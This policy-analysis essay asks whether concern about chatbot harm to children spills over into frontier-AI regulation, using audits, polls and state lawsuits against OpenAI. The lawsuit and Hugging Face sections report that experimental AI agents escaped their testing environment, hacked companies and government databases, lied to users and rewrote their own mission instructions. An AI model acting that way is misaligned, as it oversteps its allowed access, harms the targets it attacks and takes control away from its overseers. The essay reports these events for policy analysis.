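The closest thing to real-world evidence is the Google search data that Trippenbach's team collected. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the prominent warnings of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 with news coverage of Adam Raine's death. Searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time. Concern about his death may have carried over to extinction risk, since someone who had just read about him might look up what else AI could do. The rise may also have been a short burst of interest in AI in general, and the data don't show whether people were worried or merely curious.

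California votes soon afterwards don't suggest that the outcry helped SB 53, the state's frontier AI bill. The bill met more opposition in the state Senate that September than it had at first, probably because it had become stricter.

### Allies

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is the clearest evidence of an alliance. It makes demands about both children's safety and superintelligence, so an organisation that endorses it endorses both. The table groups some of the organisations that endorsed it by their main interest.

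| Main interest | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Children and families | Parents RISE!, David's Legacy Foundation, Heat Initiative, Institute for Family Studies |
| Catastrophic risks from AI | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI |
| Workers | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
| Religion | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
| Conduct of technology companies | Tech Oversight Project, Center for Countering Digital Hate, Public Citizen |

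Several of these groups, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Tech Oversight Project, were already working on chatbots and children. The Seismic Foundation signed too, so some of the people who recommend starting with harms to children are helping to build the alliance.

An organisation gives up very little by signing a declaration. A harder test came three months later, when the White House offered to support children's bills in return for preemption of state AI laws. Some children's groups were willing to accept such a deal on the right terms. They may not have signed the Declaration, but any children's group would struggle to explain to its supporters why it had turned down a good bill for the sake of rules on frontier models. No group is publicly known to have turned one down for that reason.

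### An audit written for children

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill, because it might have kept minors off chatbots altogether. The original, broader version would have required AI companies to put their products through a safety audit, according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, preferred that version to the "watered-down" one that reached the governor. Like the bill's author, he compares chatbots to car seats. He also thinks that such testing, if governments applied it broadly, would help reduce the risk that people use AI to develop weapons or lose control of it.

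Whether an audit designed to protect children would catch a dangerous capability depends on what the auditors look for. The table compares the audit that such a law would probably produce with a test designed for catastrophic risks.

| | Audit for children | Test for catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the tester imitates | A child or teenager | A skilled attacker, or nobody if the model acts by itself |
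| Version of the model | The one that children will use | The most capable one, with and without safeguards |
| Timing | Before children can use it | During development, and before the company's own staff rely on it |
| What counts as failure | The model gives a harmful reply | The model is able to do something catastrophic |

Testing a chatbot for child safety overlaps in places with testing it for frontier risk. An auditor posing as a violent teenager might discover that the chatbot gives practical help with a weapon. But only someone with training in biology is likely to recognise expert help with a biological weapon, and a child-safety auditor has little reason to ask for it. A chatbot can also pass a child-safety audit by refusing to answer, even though the underlying model is still able to help. An adult who gets round the refusal, or a thief who copies the model, can still use that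 ability.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the clearest example of this gap. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their testing environment and hacked into the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes its usual protections while it trains and experiments with models. Children could not use those experimental models, so an audit before release to children would not have needed to cover them.

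An audit's indirect benefits are more promising. It would create a body of independent auditors with access to companies' models, and officials would learn to read their reports. Companies would get used to waiting for the results before they released a product. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on this argument. They list measures that a child's death might prompt and that legislators could later extend to catastrophic risks:

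- safety testing before release;
- independent audits;
- legal liability;
- transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

California's Adam's Law is a partial example, but its audits cover risks to children, and the reports stay confidential, which limits what officials will learn from them.

Many other rules for children are a much weaker basis for regulating frontier AI. An age limit determines who may use a model but doesn't restrict what the company builds. Stanton Glantz saw a similar trap in limits on youth access to cigarettes. Trippenbach's team concedes that spillover is "not automatic", and that a campaign about immediate harms could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, or lead the industry to dismiss it as a moral panic.

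Rules on a chatbot's design reach further. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Transformer that adults are just as vulnerable as children to manipulation and persuasion, so limits on flattery would benefit everybody. Such a rule might well change the model itself, but making a model less flattering doesn't reduce its ability to break into a computer network.

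Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is glad that policymakers take child safety seriously but fears "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Ideally, he would like federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies, with harm to children as one of the risks they cover. Such rules would work for OpenAI, whose products raise both child safety and frontier risks. They would not cover companies that are not frontier developers, such as Character.AI, unless legislators added rules for them.

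Polls show that a child-safety audit of AI products would be popular. Transformer cites a British poll in which 78% wanted the products to pass safety checks before children could use them, and an American one in which 90% wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology industry's growth. Neither poll shows that voters would care whether the audit also covered cyberattacks or biological weapons.

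### Rogue agents in the suits against OpenAI

Blame has carried over more visibly than concern or legal tools. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, over harm to teenagers and deception of adults. Fortune reports that they also accused the company of creating rogue AI models that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new mission instructions. One complaint called these models "cyberhacking agents". Idaho's complaint attributed lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" to the same reckless behaviour.

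The charge of deception links harm to children with frontier AI risk. The states say that OpenAI misled people into thinking it had tested ChatGPT adequately, and that it should have foreseen both the danger to teenagers and the danger from rogue agents. A false assurance about testing can mislead a business that depends on its computers as easily as a parent, so evidence of hurried testing might support both claims. Evidence of injury is much less useful for linking the two, since Adam Raine's chat logs, for example, don't show how well OpenAI contained its experimental agents.

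Iowa went furthest, with a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A count is a distinct legal claim, so Iowa will have to prove this one separately from its claims about teenagers in the same lawsuit. It could win on one subject and lose on the other.

The order of events helps to explain how they came together.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Subject |
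|---|---|---|
| April 29 | Iowa's attorney general asks to hire a law firm to investigate OpenAI | ChatGPT and other products |
| June 12 | OpenAI says it is cooperating with a coalition of state attorneys general | A wide range of topics |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| August 3 | Iowa announces a letter to OpenAI from 15 states | Agents |
| August 21 | Alabama announces an investigation | Agents |
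| October 14 | Eight states sue | Teenagers, adults and agents |
| Mid-November | Oregon sues | Teenagers |
| Mid-November | California sues | Agents |

Iowa was thus investigating OpenAI's ordinary products before the attack, and when the agents got loose it could add them to that investigation. In its April request, *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state proposed a contingent fee, which makes the firm's payment depend on the result and gives it a reason to look for more claims. Attorney General Brenna Bird had earlier joined dozens of other attorneys general in a letter to AI companies (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*). By June a coalition of states was investigating OpenAI too, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Earlier concern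 about ChatGPT, including concern about children, probably made the October claims easier to bring.

The attack itself still made the larger difference. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published the August letter and announced it in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In the letter, the states complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That demand concerned how a company develops its models, whereas 44 attorneys general had wished the AI companies success in their letter about children a year earlier.

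California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a state can sue a frontier developer without mentioning teenagers. California was not among the eleven states that had accused the company of harming children. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. The complaint relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are general laws like those behind the other states' suits.

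California alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI said in October that it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. California describes later discoveries as similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases of health information. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as similar, and no court has yet tested either.

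Frontier AI risk still has no victim like Adam Raine. The attack hit Hugging Face, a company, and a hacked server will not move senators the way a bereaved father can. That makes it harder to build a public campaign around the attack, but officials have still acted without waiting for a death, as when states wrote to OpenAI in August.

Blame affects fewer companies than a law does, because it attaches to a particular company. OpenAI has both teenage users and frontier models, so the same attorney general can accuse it over both harm to children and frontier AI risk. Accusers have no similar child-safety charge to build on against a frontier developer whose products children hardly use.

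Even where blame carries over, it may not limit what a company builds. If a court finds that OpenAI deceived parents, the obvious remedies are penalties and an order to make more accurate claims. Texas has asked for much more, including a court-appointed evaluator who would have to approve new models. A lawsuit largely about children would then restrict frontier development, but no court has granted the request.

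### Incidents, warnings and the Senate draft

Much of what looks like concern about children carrying over to frontier AI may have a simpler cause. In 2026 a leading developer lost control of its agents, and people inside the industry were warning of catastrophe. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Officials who took this seriously could worry about frontier AI without first worrying about teenagers.

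Such warnings can also partly replace the kind of internal papers used as evidence against R.J. Reynolds, and nobody needs a lawsuit to obtain them. California says that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so the state can use those warnings to argue that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI can reply that warning about a risk is responsible, but this defence is weaker if the company then failed to take the precautions it had promised.

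Polls do not show how much the attack and the warnings changed public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that a steady share of people in various polls, about 60%, were concerned about losing control of AI. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy's May report on British opinion, found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried the public and politicians more than job losses did. The report came out two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain this finding. Company leaders' warnings might explain it, but a single poll cannot show whether concern had risen, or why.

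Teneo's result also seems to conflict with the American message test, in which jobs came first and extinction last. Opinion may differ between the two countries. "Loss of control" may also sound much less remote than extinction, particularly to people who use AI at work. Or people may worry most about one danger but be more willing to sign a petition about another. In Social Change Lab's trial, job losses ranked well below environmental damage as a reason to act, although they are the harm people mention most often without prompting.

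The Senate's draft bill on frontier AI is better evidence of what moved officials. By September 2026 negotiators had a text that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The bill dealt with the models themselves, and the power to block them goes well beyond anything in the main children's bills. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier. The timing is consistent with incidents having driven the bill but doesn't prove it, because the White House and many Republicans had wanted to override state AI laws for more than a year.

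Concern for children may even have delayed the draft, since Ted Cruz gave it as his reason for cancelling a Senate Commerce Committee session that summer. He may have had other reasons, because preemption was controversial and may not have had the votes. But a committee has limited time, and a popular children's bill can take time from a harder bill on frontier models. Hoes and Gilardi found no such competition in their experiments, but they studied the views of ordinary people, who do not have to divide limited time between bills.

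The attack and the warnings therefore explain most of the official action on frontier AI in 2026 better than the child-harm charge does. The states demanded that OpenAI stop its agent tests within weeks of the attack, and California made its case without relying on harm to children. The child-harm charge explains only why several attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI and were ready to believe the worst of it.

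### Parents and their children's future

Another concern, about the world children will grow up in, might carry over more easily. A parent may fear that even if their daughter never talks to a companion chatbot, AI will take the jobs she trained for, or nobody will control it. Parental controls and age limits don't address that fear, and only measures that affect what companies build or how society uses AI do.

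There is some evidence that people think this way. Trippenbach's team found that respondents aged 65 and over with adult children reacted most strongly to messages about both children and jobs, and suggested that they had grandchildren in mind. In an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the Seismic Foundation identified a group it calls "World Guardians", who are almost twice as likely as others to worry that future generations will have a harder time because of AI. Of this group, 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, and about half worry that it will replace human relationships. But Seismic picked out the group partly because its members worried about AI and tended to be politically active, so these figures are not evidence of how common the combination is among parents in general.

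This fear also differs from the child-harm charge, which a court can test against evidence. A parent who fears for a child's future has no injury to sue over and often no particular company to blame. The fear may still influence how people vote, but to use it, campaigners would have to persuade parents that frontier AI risk is real, which they already find difficult.

Governments have so far used child protection in international agreements mainly to limit how people use AI. Under the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, governments should take account of children's particular needs and vulnerabilities, but the convention does not limit how capable a model may become. No government appears to have proposed protecting children as a reason for countries to jointly restrict frontier development. Governments have little need to, because a country can keep companion chatbots away from its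 own teenagers without other countries' agreement, though it cannot protect itself in the same way from an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad.
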